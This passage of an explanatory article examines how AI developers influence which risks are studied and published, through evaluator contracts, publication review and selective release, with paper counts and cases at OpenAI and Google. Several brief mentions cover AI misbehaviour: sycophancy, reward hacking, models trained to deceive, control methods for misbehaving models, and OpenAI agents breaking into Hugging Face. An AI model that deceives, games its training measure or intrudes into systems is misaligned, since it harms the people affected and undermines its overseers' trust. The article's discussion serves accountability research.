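# Industry influence over which AI risks are modelled and forecast

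## How a risk comes to be studied, forecast and published

Industry influence over AI risk research is the effect of AI developers' commercial and political interests on what the public learns about the dangers of AI. A developer is a company that trains advanced general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies hold most of the data on what their systems can do and the harm those systems cause, and they pay for, host or approve much of the research that measures both. A government that wants to regulate them therefore has to rely on evidence they control. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) likens the technology industry's position to that of oil companies that alone held the data on fossil fuels and the climate, and had convincing legal reasons to keep it private.

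Industry influence over research on risks is older than AI. Tobacco and asbestos companies hid research on the harms of their products for decades. Studies with an industry sponsor also tend to reach conclusions that favour the sponsor, which researchers call the "funding effect". *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* describes this pattern as well established across many fields, whatever the quality of the methods. Most of the influence that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe works through ordinary decisions about what to study and what to release, and doesn't require fraud.

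### Modelling, evaluating and forecasting

Modelling a risk means describing how the harm would come about. For example, a chatbot might help an amateur make a biological weapon. A model of that risk lists the steps from intention to attack and identifies those at which amateurs now fail, because a chatbot that helps only with the easy steps adds little to the risk. Tests aimed at the hard steps are called bottleneck assessments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, notes that these assessments rely on experts to identify the capabilities that matter most.

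A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. For example, OpenAI published GDPval in 2025, using tasks that professionals from 44 occupations helped to design from their own work. Expert graders compared the models' output with a human's without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that OpenAI's own models went from winning roughly 10% of comparisons to 35% in a year, and that Claude Opus 4.1, from its rival Anthropic, came very close to matching the humans. OpenAI points out that such scores can also depend on the "harness", the software through which a model uses tools and recovers from mistakes.

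A forecast attaches a date or a probability to an event. An invented example is "There is a 5% chance that an attack planned with AI help kills more than 50 people before 2030." Forecasters need some model of how the harm would happen, and they read evaluations to judge how near it is, so they have no basis for forecasting a risk that nobody has modelled or tested.

Developers describe much of this work in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. A system card is released with a particular model and describes that model's tests and safeguards.

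### Who decides

Before a worry becomes a published finding, someone has to choose the question, grant access to the data and the model, agree to publication, and settle the wording. Who makes each decision depends on the kind of organisation, and the table shows the usual arrangement. "Outside evaluator" means an organisation, other than the developer, that tests a model or investigates an incident.

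| | Developer | Outside evaluator | Government institute | Forecasting group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Research and safety managers | Its own staff, within a scope agreed with the developer | Its leaders, under government priorities | Whoever writes or commissions the question |
| Data and model access | Managers, security staff and lawyers | The developer | Mostly the developer, under voluntary agreements | Nobody in particular: forecasters mostly use public material |
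| Publication | Managers, lawyers and communications staff | The evaluator, often with the developer's approval | The institute, within official rules and its agreements | The group, or the client who paid |
| Wording | Authors and their reviewers | The evaluator in its own report, the developer in the system card | Staff and the officials who clear the text | The question-writer, then whoever picks the headline number |

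Industry influence is hardest to trace in the choice of question, because a study that was never run has no result to suppress. Developers' internal teams carry out the assessments that safety frameworks call for, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessment as an addition "where appropriate". OpenAI's framework promises outside stress-testing of safeguards if the company decides that a release warrants it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that framework 25% for third-party replication of its tests. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

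Food research shows how a sponsor can influence a field through the questions it funds. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a survey of projects sponsored by the food industry, of which 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% at highly processed food. Exercise does matter to health, and all of those projects may have been sound. A government institute has more freedom to choose what it studies. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set its own list of topics, which covers misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on individuals and society, and systems that act autonomously.

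The institute has less of that freedom when it needs a model to test. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's arrangements with the American and British institutes as voluntary agreements. Universities and non-profits are in an even weaker position. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who receives access and in what form. Researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

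A company that gives outside evaluators broad access can still control parts of their work. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the outside evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to.

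Scientists at technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval before publishing their work, through a process called publication review. Similar terms can bind outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts, which require testers to submit research for "review and approval in writing" before they publish and treat anything an unreleased model produces as confidential. The company says the review is for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on a test's results. METR and Apollo have both published reports after such a review.

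A developer can also say nothing about its safety testing. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in 2025, the system card did not mention any safety testing before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* observed that the company might have run tests without publishing the results, and that outsiders had no way to know.

Even after everyone has agreed to publish, the developer and the evaluator can still influence what is reported and how it is worded. OpenAI says in its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it includes outside evaluators' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to judge relevance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators who depend on a developer for future work may have an incentive to soften their findings.

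Statistical conventions also affect how findings are worded. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result "significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare how Meta's researchers treated favourable and unfavourable findings. One study of benefits to well-being accepted any p-value below 0.1. A collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 American election found that people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for having tested many outcomes at once, the p-value rose to 0.076, and the paper reported no significant effect. Applying a looser rule to benefits than to harms is a problem, even though such corrections are good practice in a study with many outcomes.

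Forecasting groups hold little private data, so their influence comes mainly from the questions they ask. A group that asks how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths will get a very different probability from one that asks about a million deaths, and a newspaper may report both as "the chance of an AI catastrophe".

### How true papers add up to a false picture

Selective publication means releasing some results and withholding others based on what they show. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect.

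A company runs 20 sound studies of its product. Ten find harm and ten find none. Managers approve for publication 3 of the studies that found harm and 9 of those that didn't. Readers see 12 papers, 3 of which report harm, and conclude that 25% of studies find harm, when the true share is 50%.

In general, if a share *h* of all studies finds harm, and the company publishes a fraction *a* of those and a fraction *b* of the others, the share of harmful findings that readers see is

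*ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*).

With *h* = 0.5, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.9, this comes to 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. Withholding papers gives readers less information, but it biases the share they see only when approval depends on the result. When *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel, and readers see the true share however little the company publishes. If managers had approved 30% of all papers regardless of result, the public would have seen 6 papers, 3 of them reporting harm.

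None of the 12 papers contains an error, so each would pass peer review. A careful scholar who pooled them would still get the wrong answer, because the pool leaves out the eight papers that no outsider can see. A reader who knew *a* and *b* could correct for this, but companies do not publish those numbers.

Something like this may have happened with one Facebook paper that Bak-Coleman and colleagues examine. The paper reported a large fall in hate speech after the company banned several key accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed or made matters worse, and they think this was more likely the company's first successful attempt than its first attempt. This is a judgement, and the company's records would show whether it is right.

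Selective publication can also exaggerate harm. If half of a company's studies found harm, and it released 90% of those and 30% of the others, 75% of its published papers would report harm. This kind of exaggeration can serve a company's commercial interests, because calling a system dangerously capable also promotes the capability that customers and investors pay for. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all warned that their models may soon help novices develop biological weapons, and Transformer notes that users can easily strip the safeguards from models that anyone may download. Such warnings may be correct and still benefit companies that keep their own models closed. The incentive to exaggerate capability is plainer in research on productivity. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) judges GitHub's controlled studies of its coding assistant Copilot to be rigorous, but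 still advises readers to weight them with GitHub's funding in mind. Forecasts by people with a stake in AI's success can also exaggerate AI's capabilities.

### Innocent explanations

A gap in the published record can arise without any wish to protect sales.

Evaluators everywhere have limited staff and time. In a paper that UK AISI summarises, France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises them to start by working out which results would be relevant to a decision. A risk may be missing from a test programme only because evaluators fairly gave other risks priority.

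Methods may be too weak to support a finding. A useful evaluation has to draw out what the model can do, compare it with a suitable baseline and include enough trials to detect an effect. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days on site. Mother Jones reports that the researchers handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human's. Researchers who distrust their own results have good reason to hedge or withhold them.

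AI companies may withhold information to protect trade secrets from rivals who would copy them, even if they have nothing else to hide. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to give METR's staff access like an employee's, but excluded its models' designs, or "architectures", because of the risk of leaks, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

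Companies have a real duty to protect privacy, but it is also a convenient reason to withhold or delete data. Four Meta employees alleged that the company deleted evidence of harm to children from its research. Meta answered that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Outsiders can sometimes check such explanations. Facebook, for example, cited privacy when it restricted academics' access to its data, but privacy alone does not explain why it gave private companies less restricted data for free, a disparity that Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out.

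Publishing some findings would help attackers. Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold techniques for defeating safeguards and test material on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons.

These explanations predict different patterns of publication. Staff shortages and trade secrets should hold back reassuring results about as often as alarming ones, which leaves the visible share at 50% in the constructed example. Doubts about method should do the same, provided reviewers are no harsher on results they dislike. Security concerns could favour reassuring results even at a developer with no commercial motive, because a test showing that a model can help build a weapon is far more dangerous to publish than one showing that it cannot. Such a developer could release 30% of the alarming results and 90% of the reassuring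 ones. Security usually justifies withholding the dangerous details, but it is a much weaker reason for concealing that the test took place or whether the model could help.

Some contracts now limit what a company can ask an evaluator to remove. Apollo's 2026 agreement with OpenAI, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lets OpenAI ask for confidential information to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions.

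### Kinds of evidence

Documents are the best evidence of what an organisation is allowed to do. OpenAI's contract excerpts show that the company can refuse permission to publish, but not that it has ever refused because a finding was damaging. Showing that would require the correspondence in which someone used the power. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* makes the same point about tobacco companies. Outsiders could see the bias in tobacco-funded research, but the paper could examine how companies produced it only because millions of pages of internal documents had become public.

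Testimony from a named person carries more weight than a rumour, since the witness has a reputation to lose and the company can reply, but it can still be inconclusive. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the autumn of 2026. Balesni said the company had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interest. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the decision was unrelated to their raising concerns, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Both sides agree that the researchers lost their jobs after dealing with an outside safety researcher, but their statements alone cannot settle the motive. Testimony can also be incomplete. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cautions that researchers in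 surveys and interviews may overlook outside influences on their choice of topics.

Anonymous testimony covers matters that nobody will discuss under their own name, but readers cannot tell how well placed the sources are or whether they heard the same story from one another. The news site Axios drew on more than two dozen unnamed people when it reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubt whether the companies can safely release their strongest models. That many sources are good evidence that a worry is widespread inside a company, but much weaker evidence that it is right. Inc. Russia, which relays the report, adds that outsiders cannot check the scale of the threat because the models' characteristics remain secret. The dispute over OpenAI's economic research also involves unnamed sources. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* summarises a WIRED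 article that uses four.

OpenAI announced its four evaluators at about the time that California sued it over safety failures. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Balesni recalls that outside auditors were already negotiating over access in the week he left, some weeks earlier. The lawsuit therefore cannot have started those talks, although it may have sped them up.

Comparing bodies that study the same thing under different incentives comes closest to an experiment. If their results differ, the incentives may be the reason. Medicine has enough studies to make this comparison statistically. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 highly cited trials with industry funding, and found that 92% of those funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor's product, against 80% of those with mixed funding. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical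 Industry Market Drugs* summarises a wider review by the Cochrane Collaboration, which found that industry-sponsored studies were also less likely to find harms. But a firm could produce the same gap without suppressing any results if it funded only trials it expected to favour its product.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that 47% of industry-sponsored animal studies of statins, the cholesterol drugs, gave favourable results, against 72% of the others, though the difference may have been due to chance. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has a strong interest in learning early that a drug will fail, so a commercial motive can encourage candour.

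AI offers far fewer matched cases. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and each published its results. This is a useful check on self-testing because a rival has little reason to hide the other's faults. But both companies have an interest in how the whole industry looks, and each chose its own questions. Anthropic's team said that designing such tests involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", so when two organisations disagree about a model, the reason may be how they designed their tests rather than who paid for them.

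## What companies and universities publish about AI risk

If commercial interests steer companies away from awkward subjects, company research should cover those subjects less than university research does. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

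### Counting the papers

The researchers started with 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Most came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, which they searched for terms such as "language model" and "transformer". OpenAlex has nothing from Anthropic, so they also collected papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They left out system cards.

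To find the safety papers, the researchers first kept only those whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias" or "risk", which removed about half. They then used an OpenAI language model to identify which of the remaining papers were about safety or reliability, which left 1,178. They also used the model to put each paper in one of eight categories, including alignment (making a model behave as people intend), testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, and the risks of products already in use.

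Strauss and colleagues split credit for a paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half of its citations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead marks a reference as industry-affiliated if an AI company published it or employs more than half of its authors. By that rule, a journal article with two OpenAI authors out of four would not count as industry-affiliated.

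After the adjustment for authorship, companies devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability than universities did (16% compared with 12%). The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly of models not yet released to the public, while work on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers, not only the safety ones, for words linked to eight areas where deployed systems could do serious harm. They found 217 university papers (about 6% of the universities' output) and 67 company papers (about 4% of the companies' output). The shares in the table are calculated from their counts.

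| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share of university output | Share of company output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Behaviour | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
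| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All areas | 217 | 67 | 6.1% | 4.4% |

The rows add up to slightly more than the totals, probably because a few papers match more than one area. Strauss and colleagues give two figures for each group's total output, and using the smaller ones would raise the overall shares to 6.9% and 5.3%.

### Counts and shares

The universities published about three papers on these areas for every company paper, although the companies hold most of the data on how people use their products. But the universities also published more than twice as many generative AI papers overall, so they would have more papers on most topics even if the companies had the same priorities.

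If the companies had given these areas the universities' 6.1%, they would have published about 93 papers instead of 67. So of the 150-paper gap, 124 come from the universities' larger output and only 26 from a difference in priorities. Those 26 are the part that commercial incentives might explain. The companies' share was less than two percentage points below the universities', but that made it over a quarter smaller.

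Universities don't sell chatbots, but only 6% of their generative AI papers covered these areas. Commercial interests therefore can't be the only reason the areas get so little attention.

The difference between companies and universities also varies widely by topic. Companies gave accuracy twice the share that universities did. Accuracy covers coding errors and "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact). Customers notice both, so reducing them also improves the product. Without accuracy, the shares are about 3% for companies and 5% for universities, and most of the remaining gap is in medicine and misinformation.

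Behavioural risks, by contrast, made up almost the same share of company papers (six) as of university papers (16). The search terms were "addictive", "persuasion", "sycophancy" (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and "reward-hacking" (a model gaming the measure it is trained on). None of the 22 papers dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues conclude that company labs "severely neglect" the behavioural and business risks of deployed systems. Their figures support nearly the same criticism of universities on behavioural risks.

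Even these small shares overstate how much research there is on the risks. A paper counts as medical if its title or abstract mentions a hospital or clinician, whether or not it is about harm. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers also counted as safety research.

Company papers attract more citations than university papers. The six company papers on behaviour had 581 citations in total, while the 16 university papers on the subject had 198. Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. The true gap is probably wider, because the data are missing the citations of an OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback, which had been cited about 13,000 times.

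### Which safety research pays

In an earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to work out what kinds of safety research AI companies have a reason to do. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included only technical work on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, which excluded most research on bias. They drew up 11 categories from the literature and expert advice, and put each paper in the one that fitted best.

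Of the 80 papers, 31 were on better ways of training models on human feedback and 19 were on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings. Ten dealt with robustness (how well a model copes with unusual or hostile inputs) and nine with safety evaluations. The other seven categories had 11 papers between them, and two of those categories had none: the safety of interactions between AI systems, and "control", which covers methods intended to keep a model harmless even if it is trying to misbehave.

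Delaney and colleagues asked whether each category of research would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback does all three. It began as a safety technique, and it makes chatbots less offensive and much more helpful.

Companies have much less commercial incentive to work on "model organisms", simple models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or otherwise misbehave so they can study the problem before it appears in stronger systems. The results could alarm the public and encourage regulation. They could also create legal liability, because a court may more readily find a company negligent if it already knew how its product might be unsafe. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting this work, along with "safety by design" (the search for fundamentally safer ways of building AI) and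 research on interactions between AI systems.

A company's incentives only roughly predict what it will do. For example, Anthropic's researchers pioneered work on model organisms, apparently against the company's interest. The count of zero papers on interactions between AI systems is misleading, because DeepMind had a team working on the subject and had published relevant papers that the search missed. It missed some because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords.

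Strauss and colleagues later found a similar concentration on alignment and testing in their larger sample. *Whose Safety?* (2026) tracks safety papers from the whole field, including universities, between 2020 and 2025. Over that period, interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of the papers to 32.5%, while research on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, which Delaney and colleagues had placed under safety by design, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The shift fits their forecast, but company incentives may have contributed little to it, since chatbots gave researchers everywhere a new product to attack and defend.

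*Brainrot* (2026) counts about 600 safety papers on generative AI at leading conferences in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025, but argues that researchers overlook addiction and the loss of human skills.

### What developers report about their own models

System cards, which Strauss and colleagues left out, could in principle fill some of these gaps. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by comparison, covered 14 models. Reuel and colleagues looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject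 if it gave no evaluation and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the test and its result.

Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. Reuel and colleagues' sampling method probably exaggerates the gap. They included developers' reports because they came with a model, and scored each report zero on every subject it left out. They found outside papers by searching for evaluations of these same subjects, so those papers were very unlikely to score zero.

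Changes over time are better evidence because they compare developers with their own earlier practice. The average score for environmental cost fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias also declined, though less steadily. Meta described its bias tests well for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. But the average bias score for all developers rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

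Reuel and colleagues also interviewed 10 people from commercial and non-profit developers. One said bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said of environmental impact that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything".

Profit can't explain all of the thin reporting, because non-profit developers averaged 0.56 across the seven subjects, the same as companies, and universities scored only slightly higher. Interviewees also blamed a shortage of staff and of good tests. The exception is environmental impact, which universities and non-profits reported in more detail than companies did. Developers' own early reports show that they can measure it, so fear of bad publicity explains their silence better than technical difficulty does.

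Outsiders can test a public model for bias, but they can't find out how much electricity its training used or what the data labellers earned. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned data-labelling work, and outside researchers published almost nothing on it.

Reuel and colleagues excluded evaluations of dangers such as biological weapons, so a developer could score close to zero in their analysis and still have tested carefully for those dangers. The findings therefore don't show that developers report too little about every risk.

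### What paper counts miss

Companies publish some of their safety work late or not at all. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card (Google's term for a system card), a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested internally and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published the model card. Even if the testing was excellent, a count of papers would not include it. To learn about such work, outsiders mostly have to ask the people who do it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies try to use AI responsibly, 87% of them with academic authors, and found that researchers relied mainly on talking to employees rather than on observation or experiments.

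Other studies never begin. One person interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Outsiders can't tell whether a manager turned down a study for those reasons or nobody thought of it.

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They estimated that the rise of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, led large technology companies to publish 44 more papers a year at each major AI conference than they otherwise would have, and lower-ranked universities to publish fewer. They attribute the divide partly to unequal access to computing power. Training DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero cost an estimated $35 million, more than a third of the annual budget of the world's largest robotics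 lab, at Carnegie Mellon.

Expertise and resources could easily explain some of the differences between what companies and universities publish. Many universities have medical schools and teaching hospitals, and unsurprisingly they publish more on medicine. Companies have the large models that alignment research often needs, and the computers to train them.

Expertise is a much weaker explanation for the lack of company papers on behavioural risks. Companies have records of what people say to their chatbots, how long they stay and how often they come back, so nobody is better placed to study persuasion or dependence. If companies published where they had an advantage, these subjects would make up a much larger share of their papers than of universities' papers, but the shares are equal. Either companies have studied these subjects privately or they have chosen not to study them much, and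 paper counts are not enough to determine which.

### Google's publication reviews

In June 2020 Google added a "sensitive topics" review to its standard checks on research papers, which already looked for problems such as leaked trade secrets. *VOA Learning English's Google Sought Greater Control over Research Writings* explains that Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before writing about certain subjects. According to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), these subjects included bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content.

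Google's reason was that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues, according to an internal page quoted by the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin. In at least three cases, officials asked authors not to show Google's technology in a bad light. One case involved a study of recommendation systems like the one that chooses videos on YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. A draft of the paper raised concerns including disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation, according to an extract reposted by Hasnain in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*. Google declined to comment to Reuters.

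Unlike OpenAI's contract excerpts, the correspondence that Reuters read shows a manager using the power to review. The case also shows another limit of counting papers, since the recommendation study would count as one company paper on the subject whether its authors kept or deleted all the warnings.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher who could not imagine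 the company releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, now.

An embargo on a whole subject delays welcome and unwelcome results alike, so it doesn't distort the record in the long run. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also relays a more serious claim by the scientists, that the company held back work in which Google's own models performed poorly, which would be selective publication. The scientists said the company also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is harder to explain as an attempt to make Google look better than its rivals. There are internal documents for 2020, but these later claims rest on the scientists' word.

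DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues suggest that DeepMind may have withheld research for competitive reasons, but they also point to its shift from pure research towards building products. Output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, so the decline alone is poor evidence of a stricter publication policy at DeepMind.

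### Why medicine can measure the effect of funding

Medical researchers have measured the influence of sponsors. One example is the gap of 12 percentage points, described earlier, between trials with only industry funding and those with mixed funding. They can make this comparison because most trials test a treatment against an alternative and measure an outcome chosen beforehand. AI safety papers cover such varied questions that their results are much harder to sort into those that favour the developer and those that don't.

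The comparison covers only published trials. Medical researchers look for unpublished ones using trial registers, which are public lists where sponsors record a trial and the outcome they plan to measure before enrolling patients. Anyone can then compare the register with the journals to count the trials that were never published and check whether researchers switched to a more flattering outcome.

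AI has no comparable register of safety studies. Strauss and colleagues point out that the drug, car and aviation industries face independent testing and mandatory disclosure that have no equivalent in AI development. Without a list of the studies a developer has begun, outsiders cannot tell how selectively it publishes.

As a different remedy, Strauss and colleagues propose giving vetted researchers access to privacy-protected records of how deployed models behave. Outsiders could then study whether chatbots push people towards extreme content or addictive use, but they still would not know whether a company had already studied the same question and withheld the results.

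## OpenAI's research on jobs and the economy

Outsiders rarely learn which studies a company has dropped or withheld, and usually only from insiders. People with knowledge of OpenAI's economic research told WIRED in 2025 and the New York Times in 2026 that the company had become reluctant to release bad news about how AI affects workers and society. OpenAI denies suppressing research.

The same economic finding can both help and hurt OpenAI. An employer who reads that a chatbot can do half of an accountant's work may want to buy it, while a politician who reads the same thing may want to tax or restrict it. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to show that its models can do people's work and a political reason to avoid concluding that people will lose their jobs.

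### The early work

In March 2023 OpenAI released a paper called "GPTs are GPTs", meaning that generative pre-trained transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies, like electricity. Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%. They counted a task as "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it took. Exposure isn't a forecast of job losses, since a worker who finishes tasks faster may become redundant or may get more done. But the paper shows that OpenAI was once willing to publish large and potentially alarming estimates of AI's effect on work.

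Mishkin went on to lead OpenAI's economic research team. Until autumn 2024, that team was part of AGI Readiness, a group under Miles Brundage that advised executives and the board on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI.

### Two departures

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He gave several reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, and said he found them hard to rank. One was that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output in so many ways, that he struggled to publish on every subject he cared about. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake.

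He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped to write several versions of OpenAI's own policies, but said "for me the constraints have become too much". He did not accuse OpenAI of hiding unfavourable findings, and he still advised most people who had the chance to work there to take it. He believed AI was advancing fast enough to require urgent action by governments, and one of his reasons for leaving was that people, he said, often dismissed this claim as hype when it came from industry.

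OpenAI broke up his group when he left, and the economists moved under Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, the company's first chief economist. Fortune (2024) described his exit as one of many, reporting that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024.

The team's best-known study under Chatterji began in the spring of 2025, when the Harvard economist David Deming was presenting his research at OpenAI's offices and Chatterji proposed a joint study using the company's internal data (Harvard Gazette, 2025). The results came out that September. According to the summary in *What ChatGPT Users Want*, work and non-work messages were about equal in June 2024, but by July 2025 roughly 73% of messages were unrelated to work. Work messages had more than tripled over that period, while non-work messages had grown about eightfold. At an event the day after publication, OpenAI called the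 study the largest to date of how consumers use ChatGPT, and highlighted a shrinking gender gap and the economic value that users gained.

Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the study, left OpenAI that same month. According to his METR staff profile, he previously worked as an economist and data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, and now works at METR on measuring AI capabilities and modelling how AI might speed up its own development.

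Three months later, WIRED reported why Cunningham had left, and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) relays its account. In a farewell message to colleagues, he wrote that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Four unnamed sources told WIRED that the company had grown hesitant to publish work on AI's economic harms and that at least one other member of the team had left in recent months.

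Cunningham is a named witness with relevant experience, but his phrase became public only through other people's descriptions of an internal message. His complaint was about the team's general direction, and eWeek's and Gizmodo's accounts of WIRED's report don't identify a particular study that OpenAI refused to release.

The claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) changed "advocacy" to "propaganda" and attributed the charge to researchers in the plural. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* and eWeek both say the dispute led at least two employees to leave, but eWeek's account of what WIRED's sources said about the second employee gives no reason for the departure. Both also cite Brundage as an earlier example but omit his partial defence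 of publication review. A reader of these articles might think several sources had confirmed the story, but they all drew on the same WIRED report.

### Who the economists answer to

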